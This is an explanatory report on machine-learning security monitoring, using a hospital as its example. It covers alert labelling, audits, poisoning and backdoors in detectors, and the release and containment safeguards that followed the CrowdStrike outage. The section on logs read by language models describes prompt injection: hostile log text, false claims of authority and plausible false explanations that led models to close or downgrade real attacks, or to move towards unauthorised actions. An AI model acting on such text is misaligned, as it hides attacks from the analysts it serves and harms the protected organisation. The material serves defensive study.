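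Agreement among analysts is only a partial safeguard. Turcotte and colleagues suggest giving more weight to labels from experienced analysts and to verdicts that several analysts reached separately, which should reduce individual mistakes. But if all the hospital's analysts saw the same wrong score, their agreement would mostly reflect the score's influence on them.

Time pressure can corrupt labels too. Suppose ten alerts about the scan archive arrive each day and analysts normally investigate three. During a five-day extortion attack elsewhere in the hospital, they close all the archive alerts unread. If the system tracks investigation rates over a day, a week and a month, as Sophos's does, those rates would fall from 30% to 0%, 9% and 25%. If it then starts closing archive alerts automatically, analysts can't resume investigating them after the emergency because they no longer receive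 them. Recording these alerts as "not reviewed", as with the printer alerts, would keep them out of the rates. Analysts will probably forget to do this under pressure, so the software should do it automatically whenever someone closes alerts in bulk without opening them.

Successful defence can also produce a misleading label. At St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, a model called CHARTwatch warns staff that a patient may deteriorate. If they treat the patient in time, the warning looks like a false alarm in the data. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 consecutive warnings and then simulated retraining. Each retraining reduced the model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, by less than 2%, but the losses added up over time. Leaving out patients who had a warning but did not deteriorate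 seemed to help. Similarly, a system in a SOC might isolate a laptop before a malicious attachment runs. An analyst who finds no damage might call the alert false, so the SOC should record "stopped early" as a separate result.

### Auditing closed alerts

The most direct remedy is to have analysts investigate a random sample of closed alerts. If they open 100 of the hospital's 9,500 closures each day, they can expect to find

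100 × 20 / 9,500 ≈ 0.21 attacks a day

or one about every five days. The work takes about 17 hours and costs $1,500 a day, or roughly $7,100 for each attack found. That is far less than the $200,000 loss from a missed attack on the patient-record server, but more than the $2,000 loss on the test server. The audit is worth more than this comparison suggests if each discovery leads engineers to correct a whole class of mistakes.

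Daily sampling is much slower at finding new attacks. An attack that produces one closed alert a day has a 1 in 95 chance of entering each day's sample, so finding it takes 95 days on average. It has a 50% chance of being found within 66 days and a 5% chance of remaining hidden after nine months. If auditors missed 17% of the attacks they opened, as unaided analysts did in the Microsoft trial, the average would rise to 114 days.

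An audit that finds no attacks in 100 closures proves little, because up to about 3% of all closures, or 285 a day, could still be real attacks. If a month of audits finds none in 3,000 closures, that limit falls to about ten a day.

Some companies already do random checks, but for different purposes. *How to measure SOC quality* (Peters and Hencinski, 2021) describes daily checks at the security company Expel. In its example, inspectors sample 20 of about 500 alerts and fail the day if they find more than four defects. This tests whether analysts handled the work properly, not whether software closed a rare attack. A team that mishandled a fifth of its alerts would still pass on about 63% of days. *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC* (Tevet, 2025) reports that analysts at Intezer, which sells an automated SOC, check a random 5% of all alerts processed. Checking 5% of the hospital's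 closures would mean reviewing 475 a day, which would reveal about one missed attack a day but occupy ten analysts.

The hospital can use a smaller audit more efficiently by weighting it towards serious harm. Suppose 500 of the daily closures concern patient records, scans or infusion pumps. The hospital could spend half its 100 audits on these:

| Daily audit | Average time to find a new attack on critical systems | Average time to find one elsewhere |
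|---|---|---|
| 100 from all closures | 95 days | 95 days |
| 50 from 500 critical closures, 50 from the other 9,000 | 10 days | 180 days |

For most hospitals this would be a good tradeoff. To estimate total misses, engineers must count each attack found among the critical closures as 10 and each one found elsewhere as 180, because the two groups had different chances of selection. Every closure also needs some minimum chance of selection. If the audit were weighted only by the detector's threat estimates, as in the insurance proposal, an alert rated at 0.01% would be a hundred times less likely to be audited than one rated at 1%, and the detector's most confident mistakes would stay hidden longest.

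The audit also has to continue after the system has settled in, because attackers can change their methods at any time. Aaron Bugal, a security executive at Sophos, told PCQuest that the first 90 to 180 days are especially important for reviewing automated decisions. Close review in that period makes sense for finding faults in a new system.

### Other ways to recover missing labels

Staff can find a weakness much faster by planting test attacks than by auditing closed alerts, if someone thinks to look for it. Hospital staff could repeat the dummy-scan test of their archive rule through the new viewer, and check whether the detector raises an alert, whether the system closes it and what an analyst decides. The test would also reveal attacks that produce no alert, which an audit of closed alerts cannot find.

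Such tests take preparation and could disrupt clinical systems, so clinical staff should agree to them first. As with planted verdicts, the results should stay out of the training data. A few successes are weak evidence, because a system that misses 20% of attacks would still pass all ten of ten representative tests about 11% of the time. The tests people choose are also unlikely to be representative, since they imitate known attacks.

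Later investigations can supply labels with less work. When the hospital discovers a theft, investigators trace what the thieves did and can relabel the closed alerts from the preceding weeks. This adds little work, provided the hospital keeps its closed alerts and logs long enough. At Sophos, customers report most mislabelled alerts, so the labels are usually correct by the time the model trains on them. But these labels arrive late, and only for attacks that someone discovered in some other way. A detector trained only on them would learn more about extortion, which victims discover when they receive the demand, than about theft that attackers try to hide.

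Recording whether analysts saw the system's verdict before giving their own takes almost no work. The hospital could then measure accuracy only on verdicts reached independently, and give less weight in training to agreement from analysts who had already seen the system's verdict. To get independent verdicts, it would need to hide the system's verdict on some alerts. Hiding it on 5% of the 598 alerts reviewed each day would yield about 30 independent labels, although analysts would probably raise more false alarms on those alerts.

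Suppressions, rules that hide a class of alerts, need an expiry date because the reason for them may disappear. For example, the hospital might have hidden alerts from a noisy physiotherapy device that it has since replaced. Suppose it has 40 suppressions, each hiding ten alerts a day. If each expires after 90 days and an analyst reads ten of its hidden alerts before renewing it, these reviews take an average of about 45 minutes a day. Removing all 40 suppressions would add 67 hours of reviews a day.

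Expiry dates are easy to justify for so little effort, but they are a poor way to find attacks. If an attack had produced one hidden alert a day for the past 45 days, it would account for 45 of the 900 alerts hidden since the last renewal. A random sample of ten would include at least one of them only about 40% of the time. The analyst should therefore also check whether the original reason for hiding the alerts still applies, and renewal should require a written answer so that it doesn't become routine.

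### Whether analysts lose skill

Analysts might become less able to catch these mistakes if the system handles all the routine cases. Nath and colleagues raised this concern about entry-level staff, and PCQuest lists skills among the things organisations need to retain, but neither measured any loss. For now, skill loss in SOCs is a reasonable expectation without direct evidence. Bugal also says that automation gives Sophos's investigators more time to develop new detection techniques, which could improve their skills, but the interview includes no measurements of this.

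The hospital's figures show why the effect could be good or bad. An analyst who opens 48 alerts a day at random from the full queue sees a real attack about every two days. After the system has closed 9,500 alerts, the same analyst sees about six a day and gets far more practice at recognising them. But the analyst no longer gets experience of ordinary activity, such as late billing shifts and the old scanner's strange traffic, which is needed to notice when something is wrong in a closed alert. Experienced analysts already have it, so new ones are probably at greater risk.

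Audits could provide some of this practice. A trainee who audited 48 random closures a day would see plenty of normal activity but only one real attack every ten days, so the hospital should mix in known attacks from past cases. It could also check whether skills are declining by asking analysts every few months to judge a set of old alerts without the system's help. Comparing analysts who still triage the full range of alerts with those who see only what the system leaves them would give better evidence than any current opinion.

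## When attackers influence what the system learns

The mistakes in the hospital's training data have so far been accidents, such as closed alerts that its software recorded as benign. Attackers can also corrupt this data on purpose so that a later version of the detector misses their attack, which is called poisoning. For example, thieves might spend months making large overnight transfers look routine before they steal scans, so that a later update makes the detector treat such transfers as normal. Poisoning differs from evasion, in which attackers disguise an attack so that the current detector misses it. Thieves who copy scans slowly enough to stay under the detector's limit are evading it, and the detector may still catch them after its next update.

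Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, drew up an early taxonomy of attacks on learning systems. "Causative" attacks change the training, while "exploratory" ones leave it alone and look for weaknesses in the detector as it stands. Either kind can aim at integrity, so that the system passes intrusions as normal, or at availability, so that it makes too many errors to be usable. An attack can also be targeted at one particular intrusion or indiscriminate. The first two distinctions give four cases at the hospital:

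| | The system misses attacks | The system becomes unusable |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers exploit the current detector | Thieves copy scans slowly enough to stay under the limit | They send harmless traffic that they know the detector will flag |
| Attackers change what it learns | They make overnight transfers look routine before the theft | They make attacks resemble clinic traffic, so the next version flags the clinics |

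Barreno and colleagues point out that an availability attack may force administrators to switch the detector off. At the hospital, 2,000 extra false alerts a day about the scan archive would be nearly seven times what the analysts can review. Engineers would probably narrow the rule or silence it, and the thieves could then copy scans without having to evade the detector.

### Moving a detector little by little

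Barreno and colleagues also calculated how much work poisoning takes in a deliberately simple case. Their detector accepts anything within a fixed distance R of the average of its past data, and retrains only on data it has accepted. The attacker submits records just inside the limit, and each one pulls the average, and the limit with it, slightly towards the attacker's goal. If the detector starts with N records, moving the average by D times R takes at least

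N × (e^D − 1)

hostile records, where e is about 2.718.

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 records of how many requests an account sends to the archive in one night. The average is 20 and the detector accepts up to 30 more, so the limit is 50. An intruder with ten stolen accounts reopens the same harmless scan each night until each account is just under the limit. Raising the limit to 53 takes about 105 records, or 11 nights. Raising it to 80 takes about 1,718 records, or nearly six months. Large shifts take disproportionately long because each hostile record added to the data makes the average harder to move.

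The formula assumes the best case for the attacker, including full knowledge of the detector and no genuine records arriving during the attack. Records of ordinary staff activity would pull the average back. But a detector that discards old records to keep up with drift would be easier to shift, because fewer old records would offset the attacker's.

### Files and their labels

Companies that detect malware retrain their detectors on files they continuously collect from outside, and some of those files come from attackers. Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, tested how such files can affect a detector. They disguised working malware by adding harmless components from ordinary programs, and tried the disguises on a stand-in model because an outsider couldn't examine the real one. They then labeled the disguised files "benign"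 and added them to the detector's training data. In the most damaging case, these files made up only 2.85% of the data, but recall fell from 94.7% to 86.0%, meaning the detector would miss 140 of every 1,000 malicious files instead of 53.

The wrong labels caused the damage, since performance stayed stable when the same kind of file was labeled as malware. A hospital that records automatically closed alerts as benign would introduce such wrong labels itself, as would a detector that trains on its own confident verdicts.

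An engineer could also mistake the damage for an improvement, because the false alarm rate fell from 3.2% to 0.9%. The detector still ranked malicious files above harmless ones almost as well as before (its AUC stayed at 0.992), but its threshold for calling a file malicious had risen from 0.60 to 0.79. Resetting the threshold on trusted files might therefore recover much of the lost recall, although the experiment did not test this. It used a reduced set of 12,500 files and a single round of poisoning, so the effect of a patient attacker over many updates is still unknown.

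### Drift detectors and shared intelligence

A drift detector should make poisoning and evasion harder, because it sends unfamiliar files to a person. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot studied attackers who have to get past both a malware classifier and a drift detector. Each month, analysts inspect the 500 files that look least familiar. A malicious file gets through only if the classifier labels it benign and it is not among those 500. The simulated attacker knows a random 10% of the original training data.

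Stronger attacks were sometimes less effective. A heavier disguise is more likely to fool the classifier, but one of the two drift detectors measured how far a file lay from known files, and a heavily altered file was unusual enough to be sent to an analyst. The other detector measured distance from the boundary between malicious and benign files. Heavy disguises could succeed against it because a file can be unlike any known program and still lie far on the benign side. A hospital that buys a drift detector should therefore ask what it measures.

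For poisoning, the Toronto researchers assumed that analysts label every training file correctly. The attacker creates a backdoor by adding a hidden pattern to harmless programs, which enter the training data with the correct label "benign", and later putting the same pattern into malware. The detector learns from the harmless programs to associate the pattern with benign files. This is consistent with the finding by Dolejš and colleagues that correct labels removed the damage, because their correctly labelled files were malware, from which the detector learned nothing false. Checking labels is therefore necessary, but it is not enough to stop a backdoor built from harmless files.

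Adding more poisoned files could also work against the attacker. As their number grew, the drift detector learned to place them further from ordinary benign software, which made the pattern look unfamiliar again. The researchers simplified the retraining by adding only the attacker's files, so results might differ with a live collection.

The attacker in the Toronto experiments gets files into the training data through threat-intelligence platforms, where anyone can upload and there are too many files to inspect carefully. An attacker could also use this openness to cause false alarms. If someone uploaded malware that contacted the website of the hospital's pump supplier, an automatic tool might list that address as malicious, and the hospital would get an alert every time the supplier logged in. Or an attacker could fill the monthly inspection quota by uploading hundreds of harmless files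 odd enough to get priority. The Toronto experiments did not test either tactic.

### Logs that a language model reads

Language-model agents face a version of this problem called prompt injection, in which someone puts text in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. Attackers need no special access to do this in a SOC, because outsiders write parts of many log entries, such as the web address they request or the username they try. Even a blocked request can leave its text in the log. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands*, a vendor's summary of laboratory demonstrations from August 2026, describes agents that later read such text and moved towards unauthorised actions.

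In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how often this kind of text changes a model's output. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, synthetic log entries containing four kinds of hostile text: direct commands, false claims of authority, imitations of the log's own formatting, and text made to look encoded. The model had to classify entries, summarise them or recommend a response. With a plain prompt, the attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time on average. The strongest of three simple defences, which marked log fields as untrusted and restricted the model to a few fixed answers, reduced the average to 11.8%.

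| Task | Average success, plain prompt | Average success, strongest defence | Best kind of text, plain prompt | Best kind of text, strongest defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 21% | 12% | 68% | 33% |
| Summary | 38% | 16% | 96% | 38% |
| Recommendation | 21% | 8% | 39% | 20% |

The last two columns are a better guide to the danger than the averages. The averages include text made to look encoded, which never worked, and direct commands, which rarely did, while a real attacker would use whatever worked best. The defence with the best average, a prompt that both marked fields as untrusted and restricted the answers, was weaker against false claims of authority. These got 33% of malicious entries classified as benign, compared with 15% when the prompt only marked fields as untrusted.

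Summaries were more vulnerable than classifications because a model can leave out an attack or play it down without calling it harmless. Text imitating the log's formatting spoiled 96% of the summaries, but almost none of those contained an explicit verdict of "benign", so software that checked summaries for wrong verdicts would have missed the problem.

Results on newer models are mixed. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested two Google models on a simulated company network. Fixed, instruction-like text made the cheaper one, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, close one attack, and it never worked on Gemini 4. An attacker that saw each verdict and could try again did better:

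| | Flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks closed without any hostile text | 19 of 46 | 4 of 28 |
| Share of the rest closed after one attempt | 22% | 17% |
| Share of the rest closed after all attempts | 56% (eight attempts) | 17% (four attempts) |

The successful texts were plausible explanations for the activity, not instructions. Telling a model to treat log fields as data doesn't solve this, because a false explanation is also data. The repeated attempts may overstate the threat, since few outsiders would see a SOC's verdicts. However, an intruder whose account stays active for a week can guess that nobody has escalated the alert. The study has one author, and its results have not been tested on a real company's alerts.

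Other studies from 2026 found much higher attack success rates. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 83.4% across three production models. Combining input filters, firmer prompts and output checks left 8.4% of the vulnerability. Splitting hostile text across several log entries got past filters that examine each entry alone. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models that read cloud logs and could run commands. Llama 3.3 70B ran the attacker's command verbatim in 86.2% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Filters from three cloud companies missed nearly all the hostile text inside logs, though they caught the same text on its own. A hospital can't assume from one model's results that another is safe, and it should repeat the test whenever its supplier changes the model.

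A hostile text can do harm just by lowering an alert's priority, even if the alert stays open. *ALIBI* (2026), a study of language models that analyse malware, notes that lowering a verdict from malicious to suspicious pushes a file down the queue and can delay containment. If an intruder's false explanation cut the estimate for the hospital's patient-record alert from 2% to 0.1%, the alert's score would fall to $200, and analysts would run out of time before reaching it.

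Attackers can also use logs to cause overreaction. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster at the DEF CON security conference, lists decoy investigations and denial of analysis among attackers' possible gains, along with suppressed detections and misuse of the agent's tools. *Agent Over-Trigger Containment*, an entry in the vendor Promptfoo's database, reports that hostile text adapted to the setting led response agents to contain systems too early. That is weak evidence on its own, but it matches the availability attacks in the 2006 taxonomy.

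Most of these experiments are closer to evasion than to poisoning, because the model stays the same. An injection becomes poisoning when the agent keeps the result, for example by saving an alert it was manipulated into closing as a past case in its memory. The attacker's text then influences how the agent handles other alerts that don't contain it.

### Fast learning, slow learning and frequent retraining

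Learning less from outside data helps protect a system against poisoning, but it can also leave the system less able to detect new attacks. Barreno and colleagues wrote in 2006 that a learner becomes more flexible but also more vulnerable as it relies more on its data and less on prior knowledge. In Canale's simulation, the recommended detection system found 88% of attacks of the types its rules had been adjusted for, but only 17% of attacks of other types. Waiting three months before learning from anything new would protect the hospital well against poisoning but leave it badly exposed to new attacks.

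Frequent retraining can also disrupt attackers, because the detector they studied has changed by the time they strike. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested this with three network detectors that retrained daily. The attacker had complete knowledge of each detector on one day and used it to design disguises. Disguises used that same day sharply reduced the accuracy of all three detectors. After one retraining, that knowledge was much less useful, and every detector was back above 90% accuracy. Accuracy remained above 90% after a second retraining.

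This is good evidence that retraining can make an attacker's knowledge outdated, but the experiment covers only three days of traffic from 2018. Each update drew on all the days so far, so by the second day about half the available data could be new. A hospital that keeps a year of data would add well under 1% a day, so its detector would probably change less and old disguises would work for longer. An attacker who could refresh the stolen knowledge each day would also avoid relying on outdated knowledge. elShehaby and Matrawy warn that some disguises may still work after an update, and that an update may create new weaknesses.

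More importantly, the retraining data contained no hostile samples, so the experiment says nothing about poisoning. There, frequent retraining may help the attacker. In the basic version of the model from Barreno and colleagues, where all the data come from the attacker, the minimum number of hostile records needed to move the average by D times R over T rounds of retraining is

((T − 1) / (T − D))^(T − 1)

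Moving it by five times R takes at least 3,125 records over six rounds, but only 199 over ten and 60 over a hundred. With more rounds, the attacker can start each push from where the last one ended. Real detectors also receive genuine data, so these numbers are far too low, but the decrease with more rounds still matters. Frequent retraining defends against attackers who study the detector, but it gives more opportunities to those who can add records to its training data.

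The hospital can reduce the dilemma by quickly adopting rules that add alerts and delaying changes that remove alerts or lower their scores. Each new rule needs a daily limit on alerts so that nobody can use it to flood the queue. The hospital would then respond to a neighbouring hospital's warning the same day, but take several weeks to accept that a new kind of night-time transfer is normal, with more false alarms during those weeks.

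### Source tracking and quarantine

Source tracking means recording where each training example came from, who or what labeled it, and which versions of the detector learned from it. If the hospital finds that an outside collection contained poisoned files, engineers can remove everything from that source and retrain. Without these records, they might have to discard months of good data too. They could also cap each source's share of the training data, but the cap would have to be low, because less than 3% of the data was enough for the attack to work in the malware experiment. An attacker could also get around the cap by uploading through several accounts.

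Tracking has to cover individual fields in logs. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that tools record where each field came from and require the model to cite specific fields for any benign judgement. *ALIBI* also calls for tests of whether models can distinguish verified information from text that an attacker could have written. At the hospital, an intruder can choose a program name that suggests it belongs to the scan viewer rollout, so the agent should lower the alert's score only if the IT department's change record lists the computer. This check is the most direct defence against false explanations, as long as outsiders can't edit the change record.

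Quarantine keeps new data out of training until it passes checks. Dolejš and colleagues built a filter from three models that examined different aspects of a file, and admitted a file only if all three agreed. The filter stopped 95.6% of the most heavily disguised files. The model that examined the files' structure caught 94.2% by itself, so the other two added little in this case. The 95.6% figure doesn't apply to the lightly disguised files that did the most damage. The researchers also tested the filter separately from the poisoning, so it's unknown how much recall it would have saved.

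The filter kept 84.5% of the clean data. If the hospital collected 200 clean files a day, 31 would fail the check. Labelling them by hand would take about two-fifths of an analyst's day. Discarding them would save that time, but the system would learn more slowly where drift is greatest, because models often disagree about unfamiliar files.

### Comparison with a frozen model

Some hostile data will pass any filter, so engineers should also examine what the detector has learned. Barreno and colleagues suggested testing a newly trained detector on known intrusions, variants of them and random points nearby. If the detector misses unusually many of these, someone may have tampered with its training. They called their defences speculative. A detector with a backdoor would pass this test because the known intrusions don't contain the attacker's pattern.

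Another check is to run a frozen model, an older version that was trained on trusted data and no longer updates, beside the current one on live events. Engineers then look for events that only the frozen model rates as dangerous. Comparing each version only with the one before can miss gradual poisoning, just as it can miss gradual drift. If every fortnightly update raised the hospital's limit on archive requests by three, the limit would go from 50 to 89 in six months. A frozen model from the start of that period would still flag an account that sent 80 requests.

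A frozen model becomes outdated like any other, and after the viewer rollout most of the disagreements would be harmless. The hospital should replace it from time to time with a model trained only on data that has passed quarantine and review. The frozen model also can't reveal a pattern that the attacker hasn't used yet, and it doesn't help if its training data was already poisoned when engineers froze it.

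### Reviewing changes that lower priority

Analysts can examine the most important disagreements between two models, but not all of them. The hospital could require a person to approve any update, rule exception or stored correction that would lower the scores of alerts about patient records, scans or infusion pumps by more than half. Software should group the affected alerts by cause, because an attacker could otherwise flood analysts with alerts to review. If an update would lower 300 scores because of files from one outside collection, the analyst should see one approval request that names the collection, not 300 separate alerts.

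For language models, a fixed policy can limit which alerts a manipulated verdict can affect. In Canale's complete system, every alert with a high risk score bypasses the model and goes to an analyst, and the model can close other alerts only when it reports at least 90% confidence. Of the 127 attacks that the system detected in three simulations, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict, and Gemini 4 hid none of the other 25 from them. In three new simulations, Gemini 4 hid four attacks, so the policy reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

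Canale also tested the persistent attacker against this system. The attacker tried to hide seven attacks and failed with all of them, partly because each attack had set off other alerts that the attacker's text couldn't reach. Seven attacks is a small sample, so the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 35%. An attack on the hospital's infusion pumps might produce only one alert, which is a good reason to keep the rule that a person reviews every alert from the pumps.

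## When updates and automatic responses outrun human checking

A security system can also do serious harm without an attacker if its changes take effect before anyone can check them. Two fast actions carry this risk: releasing a revised threat model to many machines at once, and automatically containing a suspected attack. A bad release affects every machine that receives it, while a bad containment decision usually affects one computer or account, though software can make hundreds of such decisions in a minute. The two actions need different safeguards because the hospital can usually hold back an update for a few hours, but waiting that long to contain an attack may be far too slow.

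### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that made more than 8 million Windows computers restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The update contained rules, which CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) calls behavioural heuristics and distinguishes from the AI models in the same product. The failure is still relevant to learned models because vendors also send those to large numbers of machines.

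CrowdStrike's product runs a program called a sensor on each computer. New versions of the sensor bring new code and AI models. Between versions, the company sends extra detection rules from the cloud, so that it can respond to new attacks without changing the sensor's code. The fault took five months to appear:

1. In February 2024, a new sensor version introduced a template for rules about attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The template's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20.
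2. CrowdStrike ran 12 automated test cases. All of them had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read the missing value. The template also passed a stress test, and the first few rules based on it worked because they used the same wildcard.
3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike prepared two more rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. A validation program compared them with the template's definition, found 21 fields in both, and passed them.
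4. On customers' computers, the sensor looked for a 21st value and read memory beyond the end of its list. The code ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike had tested the template when it was new but did not run each later rule on a sensor before release. Several months of successful releases were weak evidence of safety because none had used the faulty field.

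Customers could choose which sensor version to run, but this did not protect them because the rules arrived separately from sensor updates. A hospital that deliberately stayed a version or two behind would still have received the file if its sensors were recent enough to contain the template.

CrowdStrike then corrected the number of fields, made the sensor check the length of its list before reading from it, and added tests that put a specific value in every field. It also began testing every new rule, releasing rules in stages, and letting customers choose where and when to receive them. The code corrections prevent this particular fault, but staged release and customer control are more valuable because they limit the damage from faults nobody has thought of.

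### Releasing updates in stages

In a staged release, an update goes first to a few computers and reaches the rest only if those keep working. Suppose the hospital has 5,000 computers. Its engineers could update 50, wait two hours, update another 500, wait two more hours, and then update the rest. If the update crashed every computer it reached, only the first 50 would crash.

Rarer faults are harder to catch. If an update crashes only one computer in 100, perhaps those with an old scanner driver, a test on 50 randomly chosen computers has about a 60% chance of missing the fault. With 500 computers, the chance is below 1%. The engineers should therefore include at least one of each kind of machine in the first group, using spare units of any clinical equipment.

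Waiting also has a cost, because most computers go without the new rule for four hours. Suppose one update in 1,000 crashes every computer it reaches, at a cost of $200 per computer. Updating all 5,000 computers at once then has an expected cost of $1,000, compared with $10 if only the first 50 crash. On an ordinary day, there might be a one in 10,000 chance that the attack described in the rule arrives during those four hours and succeeds because the rule is missing. If that attack would cause a $200,000 loss, waiting adds $20 to the expected cost of staging. The total is then $30, so staging is clearly better than updating every computer at once.

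If an extortion gang is attacking neighbouring hospitals and that chance rises to 5%, waiting four hours costs $10,000, so the engineers should move faster. Even then, a 20-minute trial on 50 computers would cost about $830 if the risk is spread evenly over the four hours, and would save about $990. A trial that short would very probably have caught CrowdStrike's fault, because the sensor crashed the next time Windows sent it the relevant kind of notification.

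Staged release works best for catching faults that show up in data from the updated machines, such as the crashes, jumps in false positives and performance problems that CrowdStrike lists. A new detector that misses attacks could pass every stage, so the hospital would still need to test it on past attacks before release.

### Rolling back

Rollback, or restoring the previous version, has to work even when the new version has disabled the computer, since a machine that keeps restarting may not stay on long enough to download a fix. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of sensors online was back to more than 97% of its pre-update level five days after the failure and about 99% after ten.

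Restoring an old detector doesn't reverse what the new one has done. If a faulty version ran at the hospital for six hours, it might have closed about 2,375 alerts. Engineers should rescore those alerts with the restored version and reopen any that it would have shown to analysts. They should also review any containment that the faulty version triggered and keep its verdicts out of the training data.

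The old version may have its own faults. In the NIST draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) advise organisations to test backups of models and datasets for poisoning or drift, and to define in advance what should trigger a rollback. The hospital might restore the old version automatically if two computers in the first group crash or if false alerts double within an hour.

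### The argument for automatic containment

It is harder to justify delaying containment, because an intruder can keep working during the wait. The argument for letting a system contain attacks by itself has three premises:

- Attacks finish before a person can act.
- Delay costs more than a mistaken response.
- The system is accurate enough to decide alone.

All three must hold for the same action on the same machine. Even if attacks on infusion pumps were very fast, the hospital shouldn't let software disconnect a pump if a mistake could kill a patient.

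Vendors tend to stress speed. Google Cloud (2026), which sells security services, told public-sector customers that faster attacks make human-speed triage "obsolete". Many practitioners are warier, and the forum posts that Nath and colleagues analysed were mostly negative about the autonomy of language models.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) also urges caution where AI directly controls physical equipment, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Operational technology means the computer systems that control such equipment. Nine agencies from seven countries issued the guidance jointly, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart.

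### How fast attacks move

Security companies publish several measures of attack speed, and they give very different impressions:

| Measure | Earlier figure | Figure for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Median time before one criminal group hands its access to another | More than 8 hours (2022) | 22 seconds |
| Average time before a criminal intruder spreads to another computer | Not given here | 29 minutes |
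| Median time before anyone detects an intruder | 11 days (previous reporting period) | 14 days |

The 22-second figure comes from Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026*, which draws on investigations by its security firm Mandiant. It mostly reflects a change in how criminals divide their work. The group that breaks in now often installs a second group's software during the initial infection, so the second group has access almost immediately but still has to do the damage. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations showed this division of labour. The 22-second figure is therefore weak evidence that human triage is obsolete.

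The 29-minute average comes from CrowdStrike (2026), which also sells automated defences. The fastest case it reported took 27 seconds. This measure is more useful to the hospital because containment works best while the intruder is still on one computer. If an alert waits in the queue for an hour, the analyst will often be too late to stop the intruder from spreading. Opening it within five minutes will often be soon enough, although an average doesn't show how often.

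An attack continues after the intruder spreads to a second computer. *SherAgent* found that most attacks ended within four hours. People may therefore have only minutes to stop an intruder from spreading, but an hour or more to prevent the worst of the theft or encryption.

Detection time rose to 14 days, which Mandiant attributes largely to long-term espionage and operations by North Korean IT workers. These intrusions give people plenty of time to act, but automatic containment wouldn't stop them any sooner, because it can begin only after an alert.

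Attacks run by AI agents could leave people much less time to respond. Megas and colleagues write that incidents started by AI can move at "faster-than-human speeds", although they expect the same containment methods to work. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports similar concerns from a NIST workshop with more than 400 participants, about both automated attacks and failures of an organisation's own agents. These are specialists' expectations, not measurements, but they are plausible enough for the hospital to plan for.

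For now, some attacks finish before a person can act, but many do not. That premise is most convincing for criminal attacks on ordinary computers at night, when an alert might go unanswered for hours.

### Weighing delay against a mistaken response

Let p again be the threat estimate, W the cost of a mistaken response and D the cost of delay. If the system waits for a person, the expected loss is p × D. If it acts at once, the expected loss is (1 − p) × W, because the mistake happens only when the alert is false. The system should contain the suspected attack when

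p × D > (1 − p) × W

which simplifies to

p > W / (W + D)

Suppose the delay would cost the hospital $20,000 whether the machine is a laptop or the server that controls the drug-dispensing cabinets. Isolating the laptop by mistake costs $200, but isolating the server by mistake costs $50,000, because nurses can't get medicines for their patients on time.

| Machine | W | D | Contain when p is above |
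|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | $200 | $20,000 | 1% |
| Drug-dispensing server | $50,000 | $20,000 | 71% |

If an alert has a 30% chance of being real, waiting has an expected cost of $6,000 for either the laptop or the server. Isolating the laptop has an expected cost of $140, and isolating the server has an expected cost of $35,000. The system should therefore isolate the laptop at once but leave the server connected while it calls someone.

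D must be what the hospital would save by acting immediately, minus the cost of the disruption that isolation causes even when the attack is real. Subtracting that cost hardly matters for the laptop. But if the $20,000 for the server did not account for it, isolating the server would never be worthwhile, because the hospital would lose $50,000 of dispensing to prevent $20,000 of damage.

D also depends on how quickly people respond. If an on-call analyst can answer within ten minutes, D might fall to $4,000, which would raise the threshold to about 5% for the laptop and 93% for the server. Paying for a better on-call rota can therefore be an alternative to giving the system more autonomy, especially for machines that are expensive to disconnect.

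W also changes. If mistakenly isolating the dispensing server costs only $10,000 at 03:00, when nurses give few medicines, the threshold falls to 33%. A less drastic response can lower it further. Suppose cutting only the server's internet connection costs $1,000 if the alert is false and prevents half the harm if it is real. The threshold is then 1,000/(1,000 + 10,000), or about 9%. Looking for a cheaper response like this will often help the hospital more than arguing about whether software should be allowed to isolate the whole server.

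### Whether the system is accurate enough

The rule works only if p is calibrated. Suppose the system gives alerts on the dispensing server an 80% chance of being real, but only half of them are. Isolating the server then has an expected cost of $25,000, compared with $10,000 for waiting. Each automatic isolation would lose $15,000 on average, even though the system would seem to be following the rule correctly.

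The hospital could measure this by having the system record what it would have isolated, without acting, and having analysts investigate. If 16 of 20 such alerts on the server were real, the true share could still be anywhere between about 56% and 94%, so the hospital couldn't conclude that it exceeds 71%. With 160 out of 200, the range would narrow to about 74–85%. The hospital can establish accuracy fairly quickly for laptops, but one server will probably never produce 200 high-scoring alerts, so it can't do the same for the machines where mistakes do the most harm.

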